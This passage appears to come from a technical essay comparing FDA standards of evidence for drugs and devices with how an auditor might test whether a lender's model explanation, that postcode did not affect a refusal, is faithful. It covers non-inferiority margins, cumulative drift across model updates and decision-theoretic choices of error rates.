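| Chance that the drug works, before any trial | After one successful trial | After two successful trials |
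|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | Under 0.1% |

The FDA gives the example of a disease and a drug that scientists don't understand well. Relying on one trial at the usual 2.5 per cent significance level may then let through too many false positives, so the agency may set a stricter level.

By this reasoning, an explanation of a neural network will often need more than one test. Researchers rarely understand a network's mechanism as well as they understand a drug aimed at a single faulty enzyme, and popular attribution methods have sometimes done no better than guessing. If only a tenth of lenders' postcode claims were true, and the auditor's test passed 5 per cent of false claims and 80 per cent of true ones, 36 per cent of the claims that passed would be false. Cost is also a much weaker reason to accept a single test than a single drug trial, since a second perturbation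 test mostly requires more queries to the model.

However, repeating the same test would do little about artifacts. FDA notes that two identical trials share any bias in their design, so success in two different trials may be more persuasive. For example, suppose a design flaw has a 1 per cent chance of making an ineffective drug pass.

| Evidence required | Chance that an ineffective drug passes, if there is no flaw | Chance with a 1% risk of a flaw |
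|---|---|---|
| One trial | 1 in 40 | 1 in 29 |
| Two trials with the same design | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 94 |
| Two trials whose flaws are independent | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 830 |

An auditor who swaps postcodes in two samples of applicants is using the same design twice. He would learn more if his second test replaced the postcode and property value together, or looked for a postcode penalty inside the model. Even then, he shouldn't multiply the two error rates unless he has reason to think the two tests' artifacts are unrelated.

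### Showing that a new drug is not much worse

Companies can't always compare a new drug with a placebo. If an existing treatment prevents deaths, it would be wrong to withhold it from half the patients. The company can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which compares the new drug with the existing one and tries to show that it isn't worse by more than a set margin. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes two quantities that determine this margin:

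- M1 is the whole effect that the existing drug is assumed to have, compared with a placebo.
- M2 is the largest part of that effect that doctors would accept losing.

The approval of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, shows how this works. FDA pooled the placebo-controlled trials of the existing drug, streptokinase, and found that it reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval whose lower bound was 2.1. To be cautious, the agency used the lower bound as M1. It decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 2.1 / 2 = 1.05 points. The reteplase trial therefore had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase, and it did.

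If the trial had ruled out an increase of 1.5 points but not 1.05, it would still have shown that reteplase was better than nothing, because 1.5 is less than 2.1. The agency can be somewhat flexible about M2, which is a clinical judgement. It is much stricter about M1, because a company that can't rule out a loss that large hasn't shown that its drug has any effect.

The lender's margin of 0.03 is like M2, since someone has to judge how much reliance on postcode is tolerable. The postcode claim doesn't need an M1, because the auditor measures the reliance against zero, which doesn't depend on any earlier study. But his artifact bound resembles M1, because it comes from other models and he has to assume it still applies.

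### Two assumptions behind the margin

A non-inferiority trial can mislead if the existing drug didn't work in that trial, because a small difference between the two drugs can mean either that both worked or that neither did. The FDA therefore wants evidence of assay sensitivity, meaning that the trial could have detected a difference of a given size. This is hard to establish for conditions such as depression, where even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo.

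Someone could make the same mistake with explanation methods. Suppose a developer claims that its new method is nearly as good as Integrated Gradients, based on ROAR, the test that removes pixels and retrains the network. In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, a random ranking scored better on that test than Integrated Gradients did. A method that picked pixels at random would pass the developer's comparison, so passing would not show that the new method works. Drug regulators can usually name an older treatment that has repeatedly beaten a placebo, but no explanation method has a comparable record across different kinds of model.

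The auditor has one advantage in that he can include a random ranking in the comparison, as a kind of placebo, without harming anyone. He can then see directly whether the test distinguishes the accepted method from chance, and he can require the new method to beat chance as well. For most claims about explanation methods, this design is better than a non-inferiority test.

The other assumption, constancy, is that the existing drug has the same effect now as in the older trials, which may not be true. ACE inhibitors reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the treatments of the time, but patients now also take other effective drugs, and nobody knows whether the old benefit would still appear.

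Constancy also depends on how researchers express the effect. These three trials compared warfarin, which prevents clots, with a placebo in people with an irregular heartbeat:

| Trial | Strokes and other clots per year, placebo | Per year, warfarin | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINAF | 5.0% | 1.8% | 3.1 points | 0.37 |
| SPAF I | 8.2% | 3.1% | 5.1 points | 0.38 |
| EAFT | 13.3% | 4.1% | 9.2 points | 0.31 |

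The patients in EAFT had recently had a stroke or mini-stroke, so their risk was higher. Warfarin prevented about three times as many events in EAFT as in SPINAF, but it cut the risk by a similar proportion in both trials. If a company used 9.2 points as M1 and ran its trial on patients like those in SPINAF, a drug that did nothing would be only about 3 points worse than warfarin and could easily pass.

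The auditor faces the same choice when he applies his artifact bound of 0.047 to the lender's model. If the lender's scores vary twice as much between applicants as the reference models' scores do, the artifact might be twice as large, in which case the bound should be 0.094. He can check this by training reference models whose scores vary by different amounts. If the artifact grows with that variation, he should express the bound as a proportion of it.

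The FDA allows for small failures of constancy by taking the cautious end of both confidence intervals, one from the old trials and one from the new trial. This is stricter than combining the two uncertainties, because it allows for both estimates being wrong in the same direction. The auditor's rule is strict in the same way, since it adds the whole artifact bound to the interval for the measured effect. The 10 per cent false-clearance rate given earlier for the test with 20 reference models is therefore a worst case. If the two errors were independent and normally distributed, the rate would be at most about 5 per cent.

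### How careless trials succeed

In an ordinary trial, carelessness usually hurts the company. If patients forget their pills or staff record outcomes badly, the new drug looks more like the placebo and the trial may fail. In a non-inferiority trial, carelessness can help the company by making the two drugs look alike. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) gives the extreme example of a botched randomization in which half the patients in each group receive the other group's drug. The two groups would then have the same results on average, however bad the new drug was.

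A smaller mix-up could be enough. Suppose a new clot-dissolving drug does nothing, so that its true death rate is 2.6 points higher than with streptokinase. If 35 per cent of the patients in each group received the wrong drug, the expected difference would be:

2.6 × (1 − 2 × 0.35) = 0.78

This is below the margin of 1.05, so the useless drug would probably pass if the trial was large enough.

A software fault could help the lender in the same way. Suppose altering the postcode changes the model's score by 0.045 on average, but the scoring system reuses a stored score for 40 per cent of the altered applications. The auditor would measure a change of only 0.027, which is inside the margin of 0.03. He could catch the fault by running models with planted penalties through the same system, because a planted penalty of 0.05 would be measured as 0.03. The same fault would make the debt-ratio claim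 harder to prove, so a lender has much more reason to look for it when testing that claim.

Missing results need similar care. In ordinary trials, researchers usually analyse all patients in their assigned groups, even those who stopped taking the drug. This is normally cautious, but in a non-inferiority trial it can hide a real difference. Many researchers therefore prefer to analyse only patients who followed the plan, although those patients may be unusual. Schumi and Wittes favour including everyone and running the trial better, and they report that American and European regulators want to see both analyses. In November 2025, the European Medicines Agency opened a consultation on new advice about such trials, its *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

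The FDA also suggests filling in missing results as if the new drug were inferior. Suppose the lender's system returns an error for 40 of 400 altered applications, and the average effect among the other 360 is 0.01. If the auditor assumes the missing effects equal the margin of 0.03, the overall average rises only to 0.012. If he assumes they were 0.20 each, it rises to 0.029, which is too close to the margin for the lender to pass. He should then find out why those 40 failed, especially if they come from the same district.

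### Small losses that add up

Small permitted losses can accumulate when each new drug is compared with the last one, a problem Schumi and Wittes call "biocreep". Suppose drug B is 1 point worse than streptokinase, drug C is 1 point worse than B, and drug D is 1 point worse than C. Each could pass a large trial with a margin of 1.05 points. But streptokinase was only 2.6 points better than a placebo, so drug D, at 3 points worse than streptokinase, would be slightly worse than a placebo. To prevent this, each new drug should be compared with one whose effect is well established, preferably in trials against a placebo.

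The risk is greater for software, because software updates are far more frequent than new drugs. If the lender compared each version of its model only with the one before, it could increase the model's reliance on postcode by 0.02 at every update and stay within the margin each time. After five updates, postcode would move the average score by 0.10 more than it did at the start. The lender should compare each version's reliance with zero.

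### The 80 to 125 per cent rule

A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug can usually test both versions in a small group of volunteers instead of repeating the original trials. It measures the total amount of the drug that reaches the blood and the peak concentration. For each measure, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie between 80 and 125 per cent. This rule is Schuirmann's pair of one-sided tests applied to a ratio. Because 1.25 is 1 / 0.80, the result doesn't depend on which version's average is the numerator.

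The average amount of drug a generic delivers has to be much closer to the original's than 20 per cent, because the whole interval must fit within the limits, though people sometimes read the rule as allowing a 20 per cent shortfall. If 24 volunteers took both versions, and blood levels varied by about 20 per cent when the same person took the same drug twice, the generic's measured average would have to be between about 88 and 113 per cent of the original's. FDA uses tighter limits for drugs such as warfarin, where a small difference in dose can cause harm.

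A similar rule could work when a developer compresses or retrains a model and wants to keep the old explanation. If replacing debt ratio moved the original model's score by 0.10 on average, the confidence interval for the new model's average would have to lie entirely between 0.08 and 0.125. The rule would be useless for postcode, because ratios mean little when the original effect is close to zero. An increase from 0.001 to 0.002 would fail, though both effects are too small to matter.

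More importantly, a generic contains the same active ingredient as the original, so doctors can expect the same blood level to have the same effect. Nothing similar connects two models. They could rely on debt ratio equally on average but for quite different applicants, so an explanation that was true of one model could be false of the other. Regulators have also used the limits of 80 and 125 per cent for decades, whereas any limit for explanations would be new and the auditor would have to defend it.

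### Devices and the easier route to market

Since 1976, FDA has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. The riskiest, such as artificial heart valves, usually need premarket approval, which requires companies to provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. This standard is more flexible than the one for drugs. The evidence can include controlled trials, partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories, but not isolated case reports or unsupported opinions.

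Regulators consider a device effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. That standard would be too weak for a refusal notice. A pacemaker can be a good product even if it fails to help some patients, but each notice is about one applicant. An explanation method that was right for 80 per cent of applicants would give false reasons to the rest. An auditor could approve the method for general use on that evidence, but the evidence wouldn't show that a particular notice was true.

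Most of the devices that FDA reviews take an easier route, 510(k). The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use. If the new device uses different technology, the company must show that the change raises no different questions about safety and effectiveness, and that the device is as safe and effective as the older one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court observed that this process focuses on equivalence, not safety. It put the average review at 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. A company whose low- or moderate-risk device has no suitable predecessor can use the De Novo route, and later companies can then show that their devices are equivalent to the De Novo device.

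The 510(k) route has a problem like biocreep, because the older device may have reached the market through a comparison with something still older. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, which had a metal ball moving in a metal socket, reached the American market this way. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery.

Most AI-enabled medical devices have also used the 510(k) route, and developers of explanation software might want a similar one. A vendor could show that its software uses the same method as software that an auditor has already passed. This would be cheap but would show very little, because the faithfulness of an explanation depends on the model as well as the method. Cai and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients beat a random ranking on some networks but not on a newer type. The vendor would therefore also need to show that the two models were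 alike, and it might as well test the explanation directly.

Matching the evidence to the risk is more useful. A regulator could require full proof for explanations of refused loans and much less for explanations of who receives an advertisement. This would only partly answer the objection that small lenders can't afford to prove their claims, because they would still need full proof for the loans they refuse.

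### Planning for changes to an AI device

A drug's formula stays the same after approval, unless the company asks to change it. AI developers often want to retrain a model every few months, and a new review each time would be slow. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed device companies to submit a predetermined change control plan. If FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without applying again. In its guidance for AI devices, which it finalized in December 2024, the agency asks for three things:

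- A description of the planned changes.
- The methods for making and testing each change, including the results that the new version must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will control those risks.

A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To guard against gradual decline, another company that uses the device as its comparison in a 510(k) application must compare its own device with the version FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

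The lender could write a similar plan for its explanations. Under the plan, it might retrain the model every month on recent applications without adding inputs. Before using each new version, the lender would repeat the postcode test with the same margin, train new reference models to measure the artifact, and confirm that the test still detects planted penalties. If a version failed, the lender would keep using the old one or stop telling applicants that their postcodes did not matter.

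A lender that is tested repeatedly needs more power in each test. In the earlier example, with a margin of 0.03 and an artifact bound of 0.01, a lender whose model ignored postcode needed 857 applicants for an 80 per cent chance of passing. If it were tested monthly, with new applicants each time, its chance of passing all twelve tests in a year would be only 7 per cent (0.80¹²). To raise that to 80 per cent, it would need about 98 per cent power in each test, which takes about 1,600 applicants a month. A small lender wouldn't have that many, so it would have to retrain less often or pool results across several model versions, which assumes that the versions treat postcode alike.

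The plan also depends on knowing which version of the model made each decision. A pharmacist can identify a drug by the name and batch number on its bottle, but a loan applicant can't tell whether the lender has recently replaced its model. The lender should therefore record a digital fingerprint of the model with every refusal. Otherwise, an auditor could arrive months later and test an explanation of a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

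### FDA's framework for trusting AI models

Drug companies also use AI to produce evidence for their applications. In January 2025, FDA published a draft framework for deciding how far to trust such models. It was a draft for public comment, and FDA guidance generally isn't binding even when it is final. The framework covers AI that supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it doesn't apply to lenders, and it doesn't cover AI that companies use only to discover drugs. It has seven steps:

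1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence people will consider.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much influence the model has on the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the agency's examples, a drug can have a life-threatening side effect, and a model decides which trial patients can go home instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. The risk is high because nothing else informs the decision and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, a model checks that vials contain the right amount of medicine. A mistake could still be serious,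 but the company also tests the volume in other ways, so the model has less influence.

If the result at step 7 is inadequate, the company has options other than abandoning the model. It can rely less on the model by adding other evidence, collect more evidence about the model itself, add controls to reduce the risk, change the model, or narrow its use.

An auditor could apply most of this to an explanation. The context of use would specify who will read the explanation and what they will do with it. An explanation that helps engineers look for faults has little influence if they check every suggestion, so weak evidence may be enough. The same explanation in a lender's refusal notice may be the only account of the decision the applicant receives. If the evidence is too weak for that purpose, the lender could still let its engineers use the explanation.

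But the framework mainly concerns whether a model's output is good enough for a decision, and companies can often check this against later outcomes. The trial's doctors will eventually learn which patients had the side effect, and the lender can find out whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans. But no later event will reveal whether the model relied on a refused applicant's postcode.

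## Setting error rates from costs and incentives

In most of the examples so far, the auditor accepted a 5 per cent risk of clearing an unfaithful explanation by convention. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that drug researchers took their usual error rates from other industries, especially manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences from rejecting a drug that dying patients need. An auditor can instead set error rates by estimating how much harm each error does, or how much a dishonest developer could gain from a false clearance.

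### Fixing the more serious error first

In the 1930s, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson suggested treating the two errors differently. The tester decides which error is more serious, limits how often it may happen, and chooses the test within that limit that makes the other error least often. If there are only two possibilities and the tester can specify both exactly, the best test uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are under one possibility than under the other.

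For the lender's postcode claim, false clearance is probably the more serious error, because it gives applicants a false account of their refusal and could hide discrimination. The table shows how often the equivalence test would fail a model that ignores postcode, assuming 400 applicants, a margin of 0.03, a standard deviation of 0.20 and no artifact.

| False-clearance rate the auditor allows | Resulting false-rejection rate |
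|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 2.5% | 30% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 3% |

Cutting the false-clearance rate from 5 to 1 per cent would mean failing half of the truthful lenders. The auditor can't decide whether that is worthwhile using Neyman and Pearson's method alone, and has to compare the cost of false clearances with the cost of failing truthful lenders.

### Comparing the costs of the two errors

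Let p be the probability that the explanation is unfaithful, given all the evidence. Write c_C for the cost of a false clearance and c_R for the cost of a false rejection. If the auditor clears the explanation, the expected cost is p × c_C. If he rejects it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_R. Clearing is cheaper when:

p < c_R / (c_R + c_C)

If the two errors are equally bad, the auditor should clear any explanation that is more likely than not to be faithful. If a false clearance is ten times as bad as the other error, he should clear an explanation only when p, the probability that it is unfaithful, is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. This threshold is not the same as a false-clearance rate. To calculate p, the auditor also needs a prior, which is the probability he gave before seeing the results.

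Suppose his prior is 50 per cent and, for simplicity, that postcode's average effect is either zero or exactly 0.03 in either direction. He tests 400 applicants and measures an effect of 0.01. That result is about 8.9 times as probable if the model does not use postcode, so p falls from 50 to 10 per cent. This is slightly above the 9 per cent threshold, so he should reject the explanation, although the same result passed the equivalence test at the 5 per cent level.

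The auditor can also work out in advance which error rates would give the lowest expected cost:

| Cost of a false clearance, compared with a false rejection | Best rates with 400 applicants (false clearance / false rejection) | Best rates with 1,600 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% / 8% | 0.2% / 0.2% |
| 3 times as high | 5% / 17% | 0.1% / 0.3% |
| 10 times as high | 2% / 34% | 0.05% / 0.6% |
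| 100 times as high | Never clear | 0.01% / 1.9% |

With 400 applicants, the customary 5 per cent error rate is about right if a false clearance is three times as harmful as a false rejection. If it is 100 times as harmful, no result could justify clearing the lender, because even a measured effect of exactly zero would be only 90 times as probable under a model that ignores postcode as under one that uses it.

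With 1,600 applicants, a false-clearance rate of 5 per cent is far too lenient, because it would be the best rate only if a false rejection were about 1,700 times as costly as a false clearance. An auditor who collects more data but keeps the rate at 5 per cent uses all the extra information to protect lenders from false rejections.

American drug regulators have cautiously begun to accept priors. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains that a prior can add information from outside a trial, such as the results of earlier trials. The FDA has issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods to support a drug's effectiveness and safety. According to the blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the draft's first proposed approach is to calibrate the trial to a conventional error rate. A company taking this approach could use a prior but would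 still have to limit how often an ineffective drug would pass.

### When the test leaves the prior to decide

If the test can't distinguish reliance from an artifact, p stays equal to the prior. With a 9 per cent threshold, an auditor whose prior was 5 per cent will clear the explanation and one whose prior was 30 per cent will reject it, whatever the test result.

The lender and its critics will probably disagree about the prior. An auditor who doesn't want to state one can use the minimax rule, which minimizes the worst-case expected cost. If the claim is false, the expected cost is c_C times the false-clearance rate. If the claim is true, it is c_R times the false-rejection rate. The worst case is usually smallest when these two expected costs are equal.

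With 400 applicants and a false clearance ten times as costly as a false rejection, the minimax rates are about 2.8 per cent for false clearance and 28 per cent for false rejection. An auditor with a prior of 41 per cent would choose the same rates, so an auditor who follows the minimax rule acts as if he held that prior, even if he never stated one.

When a test is uninformative, the total variation bound implies that the two error rates must add up to 100 per cent. The minimax rule then tells the auditor to clear the explanation at random, with a chance of 1 in 11. Few people would accept a lottery as an audit. If the auditor has to choose between always clearing and always rejecting, he should always reject, because the worst outcome is then a false rejection, which does a tenth as much harm as a false clearance. The lender has the burden of proof because a mistake in its favour would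 do more harm.

The rule's main weakness is that it ignores useful background information. If 95 of the last 100 similar claims had turned out to be true, the auditor would be foolish to act as if this one had a 41 per cent chance of being false.

### Different error rates for different diseases

Montazerhodjat and Lo applied this kind of reasoning to drugs for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They assumed each drug had a 50 per cent chance of working. They measured the harm of rejecting an effective drug by the severity of the disease, scored from 0 to 1 based on deaths and disability. They set the harm of approving an ineffective drug at 0.07 for every disease, an estimate of the harm done by the side effects of medical treatment. They also counted the harm to patients who take an ineffective drug during the trial, and the harm of delaying an effective drug while the trial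 recruits more people.

The last column of the table applies the rule c_R / (c_R + c_C) to their costs.

| Disease | Severity | Best rate of approving ineffective drugs | Approve if the chance that the drug is ineffective is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 91% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 88% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 87% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 79% |
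| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 63% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 42% |

The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives error-rate ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. By these figures, the standard rate of 2.5 per cent is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

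Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease would justify the usual standard. They found that a trial with a 2.5 per cent error rate and 90 per cent power would be best for a disease with a severity of 0.02 that affected about 17,500 Americans, but all of the 25 diseases were more severe than that.

The results depend heavily on the prior. If a drug for pancreatic cancer had a 60 per cent chance of working instead of 50, the best error rate, meaning the share of ineffective drugs tested that the FDA would approve, would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. This is partly because the best trial would also be smaller. The estimate of the harm from a wrong approval is also rough, since some drugs have much worse side effects than others.

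Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a panel of patients, perhaps with doctors, companies and others, could estimate the costs, while the FDA would still make the decisions. A similar panel of loan applicants could advise an auditor. It would have less evidence to use, because nobody has measured the harm of a false explanation as carefully as epidemiologists have measured the harm of disease.

### How the standard changes what lenders do

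The calculations so far treat the lenders and their claims as fixed. Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that the standard of proof also affects what people do before anyone brings a case. Strict enforcement deters harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones. Kaplow calls this second effect chilling. For explanations, the harmful act would be falsely telling applicants that their postcodes did not matter. Chilling would occur if lenders stopped saying so even when it was true.

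Suppose a regulator audits one lender in five, tests 400 applicants in each audit and imposes a $500,000 fine on any lender that fails. The error rates come from the first table in this section.

| False-clearance rate | Expected fine for a false claim | Expected fine for a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $95,000 | $18,000 |
| 1% | $99,000 | $50,000 |

The stricter rate raises the expected fine for lying from $95,000 to $99,000, and the expected fine for telling the truth from $18,000 to $50,000. The only additional dishonest lenders it would deter are those who value the claim at an amount within the first range, but it would also stop every honest lender who values it within the second range from making the claim. Which rate is better depends on how many lenders are in each group and how much harm a false claim does.

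American civil courts usually find a defendant liable if the allegation against it is more likely than not to be true. Kaplow shows that the best standard of proof for influencing behaviour hardly depends on that probability. Weak evidence could justify a fine if lenders' false claims did great harm and few honest lenders were likely to stop making claims for fear of being fined. The regulator should require strong evidence if fines could deter almost no dishonest lenders.

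Under a more lenient rule, the regulator may wrongly fine a smaller share of the honest lenders it audits but a larger number of them. Suppose 100 honest lenders make the postcode claim under the stricter rate, and the regulator audits 20 and wrongly fines 10. If the more lenient rate encouraged 400 honest lenders to make the claim, the regulator would audit 80 and wrongly fine about 14. But many more applicants would receive a true explanation, so the extra mistakes wouldn't show that the policy had failed.

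The right standard also depends on when the audit happens. If a regulator must approve an explanation before a lender can use it, the decision is mainly about the future. Kaplow compares such cases to choosing a medical treatment, where a doctor considers the chance that the patient is ill and the benefits and harms of treating. This is close to the rule based on c_R and c_C. Even then, the standard affects behaviour. A drug company decides which research to pay for partly by how hard approval will be, and a lender might similarly decide whether to build a model that is easier to explain.

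Kaplow acknowledges that the evidence needed to set a standard this way isn't readily available. A regulator would need to know what the postcode claim is worth to lenders who haven't made it, and those lenders have little reason to answer truthfully if asked.

### Making false claims unprofitable

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, offers a rule that needs only two figures. Suppose a developer knows that its claim is false. It pays K for the audit and gains G if the auditor clears it. If α is the false-clearance rate, the developer's expected profit is:

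α × G − K

This is negative when α is below K / G, so the developer won't apply. If the audit costs $1 million and clearance is worth $20 million, any α below 5 per cent deters the developer. The auditor has to commit to the test before the developer applies, since the developer decides whether to apply by estimating its chance of passing.

This gives a reason to fix one error rate and not the other. Tetenov notes that ordinary decision theory rarely justifies doing so, because it usually balances the two errors. Here, a low enough false-clearance rate deters dishonest developers, and the auditor can then choose whichever test with that rate passes the largest number of honest developers. Tetenov calculates that a rate of about 15 per cent would be low enough for an average late-stage drug trial.

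Perturbation tests are much cheaper than drug trials, so they deter much less. If the test cost $10,000 and clearance was worth $20 million, the false-clearance rate would have to be below 0.05 per cent. The regulator could instead fine developers that fail. With a fine of F, the limit becomes:

α < (K + F) / (G + F)

A fine of $2 million would raise the limit to about 9 per cent. But with 400 applicants, an honest lender would then have about a 10 per cent chance of being fined. A large bank could accept that risk, but a credit union might not.

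Repeated attempts don't defeat the rule if the developer pays the full cost each time, because each attempt then loses money on average. The rule fails if the developer can run the test cheaply in private and pay for an official audit only when it expects to pass.

Artifacts cause a more serious problem. Suppose a lender knows that blanking postcodes will hide its model's postcode penalty, because the model applies the same penalty to a blank. If an honest lender has an 80 per cent chance of passing, this lender may have the same chance, however low the auditor believes his false-clearance rate is. Only an audit that cost more than $16 million would deter a lender with an 80 per cent chance of gaining $20 million.

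When an audit covers several claims, the error limit may also need adjusting. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that the right correction depends on how research costs grow with the number of claims. Suppose a lender pays $1 million in total to have twenty false claims tested, and gains $20 million for each one cleared. The limit for each claim would then be 0.25 per cent, a twentieth of the original 5 per cent. If the lender had to pay $1 million for each claim, the limit would remain 5 per cent.

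### Letting developers choose their own error rate

Tetenov's rule requires the regulator to know how much the developer would gain. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show what can happen if the regulator misjudges this gain. In their example, a clinical trial costs $10 million, and 5 per cent of ineffective drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones pass it and gain approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. If companies tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

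They solve this by limiting what a developer can earn according to the strength of its evidence. They measure that strength with an e-value, a non-negative score that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. For example, a test with a 5 per cent false-clearance rate could give a score of 20 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An unfaithful explanation would then score 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average. If the audit costs $1 million, the developer may earn up to $1 million times its score, or $20 million for a pass.

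The developer chooses its test from all those that meet this condition. If it could never earn more than $5 million from clearance, it would choose a 20 per cent false-clearance rate, because a pass would still let it earn the full amount. A developer that could earn $100 million would choose 1 per cent. A developer with a true claim does best by using Neyman and Pearson's likelihood-ratio test and setting the false-clearance rate at the audit's cost divided by the possible gain, so the regulator doesn't need to know the gain.

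Bates and colleagues also prove that a regulator who doesn't know how many developers are dishonest gets the best worst-case result by making dishonest claims unprofitable. Otherwise, the system would do more harm than good if enough developers were dishonest.

The hard part would be limiting what a lender earns from its explanations. The FDA, for example, doesn't limit drug companies' profits. A regulator could approximate a limit by approving an explanation for a set number of loan decisions and then requiring a new audit, but it would have to estimate how much each decision was worth to the lender.

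Bates and colleagues used simplified versions of FDA's rules to calculate how much a company could expect to make by testing a placebo, assuming a total trial cost of $50 million:

| Requirement | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| Success in one trial with a stricter threshold | −$45 million | About zero | $450 million |
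| Success in either of two trials | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

They conclude that existing rules might occasionally reward a company for testing a useless drug, whereas Tetenov found room for looser rules. The conclusions differ mainly because Tetenov considered an average trial, while they considered unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs.

They also criticise Isakov and colleagues for ignoring how companies would respond to looser standards. If FDA approved 27.9 per cent of ineffective drugs for pancreatic cancer, a company could profit from testing a placebo whenever a trial cost $50 million and approval was worth more than about $180 million. Companies would then probably test many drugs that were less promising, and the assumption that half of the tested drugs work would no longer hold. Similarly, if an auditor relaxed the standard because most past claims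 had been true, lenders might make more false ones.

Bates and colleagues leave out other deterrents, such as lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs. They also assume that developers know whether their products work, but a lender often won't know whether its explanation is faithful. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its postcode claim is true, and the test passes 50 per cent of true claims and 1 per cent of false ones. Its chance of passing is 5.9 per cent, so if the audit costs $1 million and clearance is worth $20 million, it can expect to profit. If every applicant were like this, 15 per cent of the cleared claims would be false. The auditor therefore still needs to consider p, even if the test discourages deliberate lies.

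*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends the model to developers that care about risk as well as average profit, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends it to experiments that developers can change as results arrive.

### Disputed, external and unknown costs

All of these methods are harder to apply in an audit than in an example, because the people who bear the costs will disagree about them. Suppose a false clearance would let the lender hide a postcode penalty that denies 400 people a loan each year, and each of them loses $2,000, for a total of $800,000. Suppose a false rejection would stop the lender from giving 10,000 refused applicants a true explanation worth $10 to each of them, for a total of $100,000. A false clearance would then be eight times as costly. A consumer group could reasonably say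 that $2,000 is too low, and the lender could say that the calculation ignores its own losses.

The auditor can avoid part of this argument by reporting the cost ratio at which his decision would change, which is (1 − p) / p. In the earlier example with 400 applicants and a measured effect of 0.01, this ratio is 8.9. If the lender thinks a false clearance is twice as costly as a false rejection and the consumer group thinks it is six times as costly, both should accept a clearance. If the consumer group's figure is 20, the two should reach different decisions, and someone has to settle which ratio to use. Ideally, someone with no stake in the result would do this before seeing it.

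Tetenov's rule avoids the argument over harm only by leaving harm to applicants out of the calculation. Suppose the postcode claim is worth $2 million to the lender and the audit costs $1 million. Any false-clearance rate below 50 per cent would deter a lender that knew its claim was false. But at a rate just below 50 per cent, the auditor would clear nearly half of the lenders that were honestly mistaken, and their applicants would be harmed. The auditor should therefore treat K / G as an upper limit and use a lower rate if the harm to applicants justifies it.

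Some costs are very hard to estimate. If postcode stands in for ethnicity, a false clearance may help hide discrimination for years, and many people would object to putting a price on that. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, recommends cost-benefit analysis for decisions in general, but where the costs and benefits aren't clear, he recommends using all the available results and considering the hypotheses of interest directly, without relying on a null model. That is sensible for a researcher, but a regulator has to give every lender the same rule in advance.

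The minimax rule removes the need to choose a prior, but the auditor still has to know the costs of the two errors. If he makes the error rates equal, he is assuming that the errors are equally costly. With Neyman and Pearson's method, he only has to say which error is worse and how often he will tolerate it. He should report the cost ratio that his choice implies, so that people can object if it seems unreasonable.

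Testing more applicants can make the dispute over how bad each error is much less important. With 1,600 applicants, the best false-clearance rate was at most 0.2 per cent and the best false-rejection rate was below 2 per cent, whether a false clearance was treated as equally bad as a false rejection or 100 times as bad. But if the remaining doubt is about the artifact, a larger sample doesn't help, and the verdict depends on how bad each error is taken to be.

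## Reaching a verdict, including when the evidence is unresolved

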